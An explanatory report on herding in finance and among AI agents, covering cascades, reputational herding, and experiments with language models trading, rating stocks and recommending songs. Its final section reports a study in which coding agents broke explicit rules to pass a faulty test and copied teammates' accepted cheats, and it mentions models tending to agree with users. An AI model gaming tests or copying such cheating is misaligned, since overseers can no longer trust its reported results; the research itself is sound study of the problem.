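Nobody seems to have measured this yet among agents trading in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study of live trading by agents that used the LSV measure or calculated the correlation between agents' positions.

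The closest evidence from a real market concerns people who use a chatbot. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studied 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. An unexpected outage cuts off all its users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market, so if small investors trade less alike during outages, the chatbot probably causes some of their similarity at other times. The paper concludes that generative AI turns individual errors, which would normally cancel out across investors, into a risk for the whole market.

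*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026) describes a more direct test in a simulation. Many agents use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents before deciding and add what they find to their context. Song varied the share of retrieved documents that the agents had in common, from none to all. The agents had the same market data and cautious risk controls, and could not communicate. They traded cryptocurrencies minute by minute in a backtest, which uses recorded prices.

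The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when they had no documents in common, and it rose steadily with the overlap to 0.41 when they retrieved the same documents. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, but individual agents did not consistently make more money.

One way to interpret these correlations is to calculate the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would carry as much information as the group. For N agents with an average correlation of r, it is

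N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.04 are equivalent to about eleven independent ones, but at a correlation of 0.41 they are equivalent to little more than two. Since Song's agents had no contact, all of this similarity is unintentional. The identical market data alone produced very little of it, so an investigator who checked only whether agents used the same price feed could miss the main cause.

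### AI agents that obey the same risk rule

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents trade shares in twenty large US companies, with returns based on real data from 1990 to 2022, and their trades move prices. Each agent checks its risk daily and trades if necessary. It also updates its view of the companies whenever its client consults it, which happens more often after large market moves.

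Half of the agents reduce their client's holdings when recent volatility goes above a target, much as a bank does under a VaR limit. Three in ten halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent. Kohli measured severe falls by setting a threshold such that the agents' own trading caused a larger five-day drop only 1 percent of the time. The threshold rose from 0.62 percent when agents held 1 percent of the market to 1.41 percent when they held 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they held 15 percent.

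The agents' views were highly correlated by design. Kohli assumed that 40 percent of the variation in views was specific to the client. Of the rest, 48 percent was common to all models and 52 percent was specific to one provider. Based on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of the market, two randomly chosen agents have a 66 percent chance of sharing a provider. The average correlation between their views is therefore

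0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

and the effective number of agents is about 2.0, however many clients there are. If there were many small providers instead, the number would rise only to about 3.5.

Kohli found that falls were not larger when one provider dominated, even though the market then had so few independent opinions. The table shows how various changes affected severe falls when agents held 5 percent of the market, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

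| Change | Effect on severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% (±5) |
| Views that depend more on the client (80% instead of 40%) | +6% (±3) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limiting agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% (±6) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (±4) |

This is because an agent that comes to prefer one company usually sells shares in another to buy its stock. Shared views therefore move money between stocks, which can distort the prices of individual companies but has little effect on the market as a whole. A risk rule, by contrast, makes many agents reduce their holdings of every stock at once. Concentration did matter in a separate test where false information reached only one provider's agents.

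The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When all agents had a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced severe falls by 65 percent, and spreading out their trades reduced them by 19 percent. When all agents instead cut their holdings after losses, spreading out their trades reduced severe falls by 34 percent, and different settings had no clear effect.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of almost 40 percent in these stocks, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they did not make the low point lower, because they sold early and bought back as volatility subsided.

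All of these results are simulated, and Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than running on language models. Kohli chose how many agents would have each risk rule and assigned the rules without regard to provider. In practice, an agent's risk rule and its provider may be connected. If twenty clients ask agents on the same model to choose a sensible point to cut losses, the agents may all choose 10 percent. Model concentration would then lead to synchronized selling through the risk settings, which the simulation does not allow for. The simulation also leaves out shared retrieval, which Song varied.

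A supervisor who relied on the LSV measure could miss this kind of selling, for the same reason that the measure can miss banks selling some of everything. Kohli found that the agents' total net trading, combined with market volatility and an estimate of how far trades move prices, explained 56 percent of the variation in later severe falls across simulated markets, while the concentration of model providers explained none.

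## Informational herding: following others because they may know more

Informational herding, unlike unintentional herding, requires traders to watch each other. Two papers from 1992 showed that following others can be sensible for each person and still lead the whole group to the wrong choice: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both, people choose in turn, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew.

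### A cascade at a fixed price

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 0, and anyone can buy or sell one share at a fixed price of 50. Traders take turns. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, which is right 70 percent of the time, and the traders' errors are independent. A trader who is indifferent follows her own signal.

The first trader gets a good signal, values the share at 70 and buys, so everyone can infer that her signal was good. If the second trader's signal is also good, she buys too. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and she is indifferent between buying and selling, and in that case she sells. Two buys in a row therefore mean that both signals were good. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the share is worth 100 are then (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.845.

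The third trader gets a bad signal. It cancels one of the two good signals, so the probability falls only to 0.70. She expects the share to be worth 70 and it costs 50, so she buys. She would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth trader learns nothing from her purchase. The fourth trader and everyone after her are therefore in the same position as the third, and they all buy regardless of their signals, which is an informational cascade.

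The assumption about indifferent traders doesn't matter much. If they toss a coin instead, the second buy is weaker evidence, but a third trader with a bad signal still puts the probability at 0.57 and buys.

A cascade can go the wrong way. If the share is really worth 100, there is a 9 percent chance that the first two traders both get bad signals and sell, and everyone after them sells too. There is a 49 percent chance that both get good signals and everyone buys. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, the two signals cancel out and the third trader starts afresh. Counting all the fresh starts, a long line of traders ends up in the wrong cascade 15.5 percent of the time. Most of the traders' information never shows up in their trades. If twenty traders pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time.

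Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a hundred traders have bought, and a newspaper then publishes a negative report that is only as reliable as one private signal. Traders can still infer only two good signals from the hundred purchases, so the report lowers the probability from 0.845 to 0.70. If the next trader has a bad private signal, her estimate falls to 0.5 and she sells. Hansen and Lee list such sudden reversals among the ways herding can threaten financial stability even when each trader acts sensibly. A herd that follows a rule is sturdier. For example, pension funds whose mandates forbid junk bonds will keep selling them regardless of the news.

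In this model, how much twenty sales should worry an observer depends on whether the traders could see each other. If they could not, all twenty would sell about 0.04 percent of the time. If they trade in turn and can see each other, all twenty sell 29 percent of the time, because the rest follow whenever the first two get bad signals. Under the same assumptions about coordination as in the toy-agent example, seeing twenty sales raises the probability of coordination from 1 percent to about 96 percent if the agents could not observe each other, but only to about 3 percent if they could.

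The calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If the first two buyers are copies of one model that read the same headline in the same way, their two purchases reflect only one signal, and a third trader who follows them overestimates what they know.

### Why a moving price can prevent a cascade

In a stock market, the price rises above 50 as people buy. Avery and Zemsky made this objection in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998). In their model, a market maker, the dealer who quotes the price, sets it at the share's expected value given all trades so far.

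The first buy then raises the price to 70 and the second raises it to 84.5. The third trader, with her bad signal, still thinks the share is worth 70, but it now costs 84.5, so she sells. With a good signal she would have valued it at 92.7 and bought. The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, and her signal is the only thing she knows that the market maker doesn't. She and everyone after her therefore do best to follow their own signals, and no cascade starts.

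Herding is profitable only if traders can learn more from past trades than the market maker can. This can happen when the market maker doubts whether there has been any news. Without news, people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their trades carry no information about the share's value. A market maker who thinks news is unlikely will therefore barely move the price after a buy. But a trader who has received a signal knows there is news, and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too.

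Hansen and Lee give formulas for a version in which the market maker puts the chance of news at 15 percent and, if there is news, 95 percent of traders have a signal. Two buys then raise the price only from 50 to 57.9. Even if the third trader has a bad signal, she values the share at 68.6, so she buys.

This kind of herd is temporary. As Hansen and Lee explain, the market maker gradually becomes more certain that there has been news, and the price keeps rising slowly. The herd's purchases don't reveal anyone's signal, so a trader with a bad signal who understands this still values the share at 68.6. Once the price passes that level, she sells, and trades begin to reveal traders' signals again.

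If this theory is right, AI agents should be more prone to cascades when their choices do not affect the price. Agents that pick a supplier from a catalogue, for example, may pay the same however many others have picked it, so the price does not discourage them from following. When agents buy a heavily traded stock, their buying raises the price, which makes it less attractive for others to follow.

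### An experiment with 32 professionals

Trading records do not include traders' private signals, so researchers cannot use the records to tell whether a trader ignored one. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (2009), Cipriani and Guarino solved this problem by giving participants their signals. They recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and split them into groups of eight.

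The share was worth 0 or 100. A white signal meant it was probably worth 100, and a blue signal meant it was probably worth 0. Signals were right 70 percent of the time. In every round, all participants said what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then picked one of them to trade, and the others saw the trade and the new price but not the signal. A participant who said she would buy in either case was ignoring her signal.

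The groups played under two sets of rules. In the first treatment, everyone knew there was news, so in theory traders should always follow their signals. In the second, the market maker put the chance of news at 15 percent, so herding was sometimes profitable.

The professionals chose the same trade for both signals in 19 percent of decisions when news was certain, and in 12 percent when it was in doubt. The theory predicts the opposite. Not all of these decisions were herding, because a trader who ignores her signal may trade against the crowd. Hansen and Lee estimated from simulations that when news was certain, about 5 percent of all decisions followed the crowd and 9 percent went against it. The rest of the 19 percent were made when earlier buys and sells were equal. When news was in doubt, about 6 percent followed the crowd. Herding would have been profitable in 39.5 percent of decisions,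 but the professionals herded in only about a tenth of those.

The professionals in this experiment had good reason to learn from one another's trades, but they mostly didn't. Although the experiment is small, it is a reason to be cautious about attributing a cluster of trades to informational herding just because the traders could see each other's trades.

### The same experiment with language models

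Hansen and Lee reran the experiment with language models in place of the professionals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon, and averaged the results. In each session, a single model made the decisions for all eight traders. The models received nearly the same instructions as the professionals, along with a record of past trades and of their own earlier decisions and reasons. The table shows the results from the March 2026 version of the paper, as percentages of decisions.

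| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Models, news certain | Professionals, news in doubt | Models, news in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow both signals | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade on either signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

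The AI models never herded. In the 9.4 percent of decisions where they ignored their signals, they always went against the crowd. They did not herd when news was in doubt, although herding would have been profitable in about 37 percent of those decisions. They also did not herd when the price was fixed, as in the 1992 models. Herding would have been profitable in 38 percent of those decisions, but they followed their signals in more than 99 percent.

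Hansen and Lee suggest that trading on AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles, but the models' independence seems to come largely from a mistake. In one session, the price was 62 after four buys, one sale and one round without a trade. Claude 3.7 valued the share at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Those values would be right if nobody had traded before. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so the model should have bought in both cases.

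The same mistake explains why the models traded against the crowd when news was certain. In that case the price moves quickly and can exceed 70 after a few buys. A model that never values the share above 70 will then sell even with a white signal. When news is in doubt, the price stays closer to 50, so a model that ignores the trading history looks like a disciplined trader who trusts her own information.

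The models' written explanations mostly support this account. When news was in doubt, the two Claude models calculated the share's value from the signal alone in 99 percent of their explanations. Llama 3 did so in about 4 percent and mentioned the market trend or past trades in 31 percent, yet it also followed its signal every time. This account is therefore more convincing for the Claude models than for Llama, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

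Professional users would presumably try to correct such a costly mistake, so Hansen and Lee ran another version in which the prompt pointed out when herding was profitable. With news in doubt, the models chose the same trade whichever signal they received in 59 percent of decisions. Profitable herding accounted for 47 of those percentage points. In the other 12, the models traded against the crowd or earlier buys and sells were equal. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

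The 59 percent figure is weak evidence of whether models would herd without being told to, because the prompt told them that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. Even then, Nova Pro never made the same trade on both signals, while Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 87.5 percent of decisions. The result shows that an operator can turn agents that never herd into agents that usually do by adding one sentence to the prompt.

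The advice may also have overstated how often herding is profitable. The formula behind it treats every earlier buy as evidence of a good signal, including uninformative buys by agents that the prompt had told to ignore their signals.

Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets of 100 rounds, using the rates at which the models had made each kind of decision. Prices settled at the share's true value with the original models. They usually got there faster with the models that received advice, but in a few runs a cascade began on wrong signals and the price ended almost 100 away from the true value.

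### How far the laboratory result reaches

The four models are old by late-2026 standards, and their failure to learn from past trades looks like a reasoning error that better models would avoid. If so, newer models might herd more in this experiment, because herding is sometimes the right choice. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

The experiment also gives each agent a signal with a known accuracy. Real agents have to interpret headlines and accounts themselves, and may do so badly. Hansen and Lee got a hint of how much this matters when they changed the colors of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The instructions stated the new meanings clearly, but when news was in doubt, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell to 51 percent, and a quarter of all decisions went against both. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong,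 while the new colors made little difference to Claude 3.7. Llama 3 began to ignore its signals, sometimes to follow the crowd.

Other changes had little effect. The models still did not herd when the researchers extended the game from eight rounds to twenty. Their decisions hardly changed when the experimental currency was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit.

### Models that copy analysts

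In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) found contrary evidence using more realistic material. They gave language models 8,868 reports by stock analysts and asked for their own rating of each company (bullish, neutral or bearish). Each report stated the analyst's rating in its first sentence. The models saw the reports with that rating, without it, and with a false rating in its place.

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time when the report omitted the analyst's rating and 94.6 percent when the report included it. Agreement was high even without the rating because the rest of the report argues for the analyst's view, so the increase of about seven points better indicates the rating's influence.

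The false ratings provide a clearer test because they contradict the report that follows. GPT-5 gave the false rating 33.5 percent of the time. Without any rating, it had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6 percent of cases, so its own reading could have led it to the false rating at most that often. The false rating therefore changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports. Mistral-7B gave the false rating 60 percent of the time and Gemma-7B only 11 percent, which Gemma's own disagreements with the analysts could explain.

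Treating an analyst's rating as a sign that the analyst knows more is informational herding. The models gained little from following the analysts, and the analysts mostly did not know more. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with the stocks' later returns and found that the analysts were right about 33 percent of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate, since 40 percent of the stocks counted as neutral. GPT-5 was about as accurate without the analysts' ratings as with them.

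Each agent in the study worked alone, reading a person's opinion without seeing what other agents had done. If twenty agents copied the same analyst, their herding would be unintentional, because each would be following the analyst rather than the other agents. The study shows that models can give too much weight to a view in their context, but it did not test whether they do the same with other agents' choices.

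### Models that follow each other's choices

A more recent experiment tested this directly, using songs instead of shares. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 that an AI music generator had just produced. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, while in others they couldn't see each other's choices.

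The researchers ran the experiment with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and created several separate groups of agents, or "worlds", for each model. Two worlds running on the same model gave almost the same recommendations when agents could not see the counts, but different songs became popular in different worlds when they could. Since the model and the songs were the same in each, the differences must have come from the agents' reactions to early choices. For all 13 models, when popular songs were at the top of the list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts.

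The researchers compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. The counts shifted the models' choices away from what they would have picked independently about nine times as much as they had shifted people's, or four times as much when the list was in order of popularity. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal as the experiment went on, but the models showed no consistent correction of this kind.

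Hashemi and colleagues caution that the two experiments differ in several ways, including that people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. Part of the effect comes from attention, because an agent can only recommend songs it has read, and the counts influence which ones it reads. When agents could read twelve songs instead of four, the effect shrank but did not disappear. A song's popularity did not make it more expensive, so the experiment resembles the fixed-price model of 1992 more than a stock market.

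More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 was close to the human result when the list was in order of popularity. The herding in this experiment may therefore fade as models improve, and so may the failure to herd in the trading experiment. Both changes would bring models closer to weighing other agents' choices correctly, which sometimes means following them.

Models followed the crowd here but ignored it in the trading experiment, possibly because the trading experiment gave them an easy calculation. A signal with 70 percent accuracy and a payoff of 100 suggests a value of 70, and a model can settle on that number without considering what others did. Lyrics and analyst reports are harder to reduce to a number, which may leave more room for the opinions of other people or agents. No experiment has varied only how easily the task reduces to a number. *AI Agent Observability in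 Finance* compares the trading experiment with the one on analyst ratings and concludes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

A firm may be able to find this out without building a whole market. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far posts would spread through a network, as long as they included how the agent responded to its contacts. Those agents were sharing posts, not trading, and had no private signal to override. But a firm could similarly show one trading agent different histories of other agents' trades and record when it changes its decision.

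### Deference as a common factor

So far the risk has been that agents follow each other on a particular trade. Nagaraj and Lee, the second of whom also worked on the trading experiment, argue that deference can make a whole group of agents riskier even if each runs on a different model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes the harm that an agent causes, such as losses from its trades, as the sum of a part of its own and a fraction λ of the average harm that the others cause. If the agents' own parts average μ, the average harm in a large group is

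μ / (1 − λ)

When λ is 0.5, the average harm is twice what it would be if the agents ignored each other. But as long as λ is constant, the result is stable because the agents' individual errors cancel out in a large group.

That changes if agents defer to each other more under stress, for example because they have less time or their own evidence is poor. Suppose μ is 1 and λ is 0.2 on normal days but 0.6 in a crisis. The average harm then doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 across the whole group. Nagaraj and Lee call this a common factor, meaning that it affects all the agents together and adding more agents does not dilute it. Using different models would not remove it, because it comes from how the agents respond to each other. Splitting the agents into separate groups would help only if the groups did not all face the same crisis.

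The mathematics is simple, but the conclusion depends on deference rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call an untested conjecture. To test it, they propose rerunning the trading experiment with less time, worse signals or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. If λ were the same in calm and stressed conditions, agents on different models would still amplify shocks that reached all of them, but their deference would not itself create a common factor.

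## Reputational herding: following others to avoid standing out

Traders who herd to protect their reputations may copy a trade they privately think is a mistake, unlike those who follow others for information. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such copying can be rational for an investment manager even though it is inefficient for society.

### The second manager's choice

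In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. An able manager gets a useful signal about the investment, while one who isn't able gets noise. Clients and employers see both decisions, later find out how the investment did, and then revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

The model also assumes that able managers receive similar signals. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that able managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while the rest see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be able.

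Suppose two managers hold shares in the airline and decide, one after the other, whether to keep or sell them. The shares are equally likely to rise or fall. Each manager has a 50 percent chance of being able. Able managers all get the same signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, while each of the others gets a random signal. An observer assumes that both managers follow their signals.

If both managers turn out to be right, the observer can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the second is able. If she is able, the probability that both are right is 0.7 when the first is also able and 0.35 when the first is guessing, an average of 0.525. If she is guessing, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, an average of 0.3. The chance that she is able is therefore 0.525/(0.525 + 0.3), or about 0.64. The table gives her rating for each outcome, and what it would be if able managers' signals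 were independent.

| Outcome | Able managers share a signal | Able managers' signals are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Both wrong | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second manager right alone | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Second manager wrong alone | 0.20 | 0.38 |

With a shared signal, the second manager's reputation is better if both managers are wrong than if she alone is right. Suppose the first manager keeps the shares, and the second gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the shares are still equally likely to rise or fall. If she sells, she will be right alone or wrong alone, and her rating will average 0.33. If she copies the first manager, it will average 0.58.

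An observer who understands this will learn nothing from her decision, so her rating will stay at 0.5 whatever happens to the shares. But copying remains her best choice as long as the observer would assume that a different trade honestly reflected a contrary signal, because making that trade would lower her expected rating to 0.33.

The second manager's copying revealed nothing, so a third manager is in the same position as the second. If twenty managers decide in turn, they all follow the first, so half the time all twenty sell. This herd starts after only one trade, whereas the informational cascade needed two in a row. Under the same assumptions about coordination as in the earlier examples, seeing twenty sales raises the probability of coordination from 1 percent to only about 1.8 percent.

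These managers can see what the first one did, so they do not have to predict each other's choices. If they all decided at the same moment, each would have to guess what the others would do, and they would be coordinating.

### When the signals are independent

If able managers' signals are independent, the second manager's rating depends only on whether she is right. When her signal contradicts the first manager's, she is equally likely to be right whether she keeps the shares or sells them, so she has no reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires correlated signals.

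Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in this model the conclusion holds only for one starting probability, which is one half in the worked case. Suppose instead the shares have a 55 percent chance of rising. The first manager gets a good signal and keeps them. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first manager's and returns the chance of a rise to 55 percent. Her expected rating is 0.49 if she keeps the shares and 0.47 if she sells, so she ignores her signal and keeps them.

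She follows the first manager because his choice is evidence about which answer is right, not because she wants to share blame. This is much like informational herding, and Moreno de Barreda asks whether it is "really herding". Her clients can still lose money. If the shares would gain 10 or lose 15, keeping them loses 1.25 on average, so a client who knew both signals would want to sell. The manager keeps them anyway because her reputation depends on how often she is right, not on how much money she makes.

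Concern for reputation can also lead managers to act differently from one another. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a manager with some private knowledge of her own ability may contradict the crowd to show that she trusts her judgment. In the worked case with a shared signal, this becomes worthwhile when she has reason to believe the chance that she is a able manager is above two thirds. With independent signals, the threshold is only 0.52. Some less able managers then do the same to look confident. Managers who don't cluster may therefore still be concerned about their reputations.

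### Correlated signals as a test

Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, proposes using signal correlation to separate reputational from informational herding. If a trader's colleagues have mostly the same information as she does, she can learn little from their trades and has less reason to follow them for information. But disagreeing with them becomes riskier for her reputation, because it suggests she missed something that able traders saw. In Yan's model, higher correlation therefore makes reputational herding more likely.

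The model predicts that a better reputation reduces herding. Yan describes a test that compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, and measures how much more the winners' behavior changed after the award. The overall results were consistent with the prediction. But an award might also give an analyst better access to company executives, and an analyst with better information has less need to copy others.

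Signal correlation would be hard to use as a test for reputational herding in trading records. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that reputational herding can occur even when signals are independent, and correlated signals also produce unintentional herding. A researcher would need to know what each trader would have done alone and count only the trades that departed from it.

### Herding in falling markets

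Popescu and Xu (2014), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Institutional Herding?*, compared institutional herding in rising and falling markets. They reasoned that managers worry more about their careers when markets fall and should therefore herd more. They found that herding was on average 40 percent greater in falling markets, and that mutual funds and independent advisers followed institutions of their own type 43 percent more.

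The worked case partly supports their reasoning. Agreeing with the first manager raises the second manager's rating by 0.33 if she turns out to be wrong, but by only 0.17 if she turns out to be right, and more shareholders turn out to be wrong when the market falls.

However, falling markets can also cause herding for reasons unrelated to managers' careers. Volatility usually rises, which can push many institutions past their risk limits at once. Traders who are less certain of their own information may also pay more attention to what others are doing. The increase in following within a class fits the reputational explanation well, but clients also withdraw money when markets fall, and because mutual funds have similar clients, these withdrawals would make them sell together even if no manager worried about her career.

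### Experience, skill and dismissal

Better evidence would come from comparing managers who face the same market but differ in job security. Chevalier and Ellison (1998), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers deviated less from typical behavior than older ones. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998) found the same among stock analysts in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*. This may be because younger people usually have more to lose from a bad reputation, but they may also know less and have more to learn from others.

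Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, examined 2,255 actively managed US stock funds from 1990 to 2009. They measured how closely each fund's trades matched what institutions as a whole had traded in the previous quarter, after allowing for company size, past returns and the stock's price relative to book value. The 10 percent of funds that herded most earned 2.28 percentage points a year less than the 10 percent that herded least.

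This gap suggests that herding managers are less skilled, but it doesn't explain why they herd. As Jiang and Verardo note, informational theories also predict that people with better information rely more on it and copy less. The trades of the funds that herded least predicted what other institutions would trade next, while those of the funds that herded most did not, so the herding funds could have been reacting more slowly to the same news rather than copying.

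Their results on dismissals fit the reputational explanation more closely. Among funds with a single manager, they estimated the probability that the manager would be gone by the next quarter, holding past performance and other characteristics at their averages:

| Managers | Herd least | Herd most |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Less experienced | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| More experienced | 4.4% | 4.0% |

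Standing apart seems risky mainly for managers whose ability the market does not yet know, as the theory predicts. This evidence is weaker because the data record that a manager left, but not why. Some independent managers may have left for better jobs, for example at hedge funds.

Less experienced managers also herded more, as expected if they respond to this risk, but the difference was very small. A manager with one standard deviation more experience than average scored about 0.15 points lower on a herding measure whose standard deviation across funds was about 7. The study is therefore better evidence that managers have a reason to herd than that this reason explains much of their trading.

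### Why a moving price does not stop it

In the informational models, traders have no reason to follow earlier trades once the price fully reflects them, but a manager still cares about her reputation. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2011) models fund managers who care about both profit and reputation, and proprietary traders, who trade for themselves and care only about profit. Both groups trade with dealers who have some power to set prices.

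After several managers have bought a share, a manager with a bad signal is reluctant to sell, because selling would make her look less able. One with a good signal will pay extra to be seen buying. Suppose the share is worth 80 on the available evidence, and being seen to buy it is worth 3 to the manager. The dealer can then charge her almost 83. In the short run the price tends to keep rising, because the next trader is probably another manager who will not sell. On average, the price falls back once the share's true value is known. Proprietary traders in this model either trade against the herd or stay out.

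*Institutional Trade Persistence and Long-Term Equity Returns* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2011) reports a similar reversal in US data from 1983 to 2004. Stocks that institutions had sold for three to five quarters in a row did better after about two years than stocks they had bought over equally long runs. For four-quarter runs, the difference was 0.19 to 0.24 percentage points a month over holding periods of two years or more. It came mainly from smaller companies and was not significant in the first half of the period.

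The paper lists reputation as only one possible explanation. Institutions might be reacting to stale information, or trading against company insiders who know more. Money flowing into and out of funds could also move prices, though excluding mutual funds, which are especially exposed to such flows, left the results much the same. A price reversal suggests that institutions pushed prices too far, but any of these causes could have led them to.

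A more direct test would compare managers with traders who have similar information but no clients to impress. The German records discussed earlier cover trades that institutions made with their own money, and those institutions still herded slightly. This herding is only weak evidence against the reputational explanation, because employees who trade a bank's money still have a boss to impress.

### What could stand in for reputation among AI agents

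An AI agent has no career, but people or other agents may still compare it with its peers, and the comparison may affect its behavior or whether it stays in use. This could produce herding in several ways, though so far they are supported mostly by argument rather than evidence.

Training is one possible source of herding among AI agents. Developers have people or other models grade a model's answers, then adjust its weights to make highly graded answers more likely. If the graders mark down unusual answers, or check answers against those of other models, training will reward agreement. The model might then stay close to the majority even when no one is comparing its answers with others, so an operator could not stop the herding by ending the comparison. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research in which models tended to agree with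 their users' views, and points to training on human preferences as a reason. Agreeing with a user is related to agreeing with other agents, but it is not the same behavior.

Review by other agents could also lead to reputational herding. If a reviewer treats agreement as a sign of quality, the agents it reviews have the same incentive to imitate as the second manager. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the observer is right to value agreement because able managers' information reflects the same truth. But copies of one base model may agree only because they have the same weights, so a reviewer that does not allow for this will reward conformity too much.

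An operator could cause herding by choosing which agents to replace, even if the agents are unaware of it. Suppose an operator checks its agents every month and replaces any that lost money when most others made money. Most agents make money in 60 percent of months. An independent agent makes money in 70 percent of months, and its losses are unrelated to the others' results. It fails the check in 18 percent of months (0.3 × 0.6), so it has a 9 percent chance of lasting a year. An agent that always follows the majority makes money less often but never fails the check. After a year, most of the surviving agents will be followers, although no agent has changed its behavior.

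Finally, the person who chooses the model may be protecting their own reputation. If the model fails, a bank executive who picked the same one as every other bank can say that everyone made the same mistake. The banks' agents would then act alike because they share a model, and their behavior would not reveal the executives' motive for choosing it. The AI Agent Index found that most prominent agents rely on three model families, which is consistent with this explanation, but operators may also choose those models because they are good.

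It is also unclear whether agents respond to the prospect of being judged while they work. Hansen and Lee's models traded in much the same way however much the experimental currency was worth, but the experiment had no penalty for being wrong alone. Nagaraj and Lee propose adding one, which would test this.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In Vaid's experiments, from November 2026, agents wrote computer programs and could see how a system had judged their teammates' work. Each problem came with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Vaid ran 17 experiments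 with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, and the record usually showed whether the system had accepted that code. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any labels. Forty-four percent of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

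The agents had made no agreement, though an investigator who found such a cluster of rule-breaking might suspect a conspiracy. In one experiment the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, but this made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 cheated without it.

Part of the effect came from learning what the system would accept. When agents worked alone, with no teammate to copy, and read that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and had not read this. In another experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

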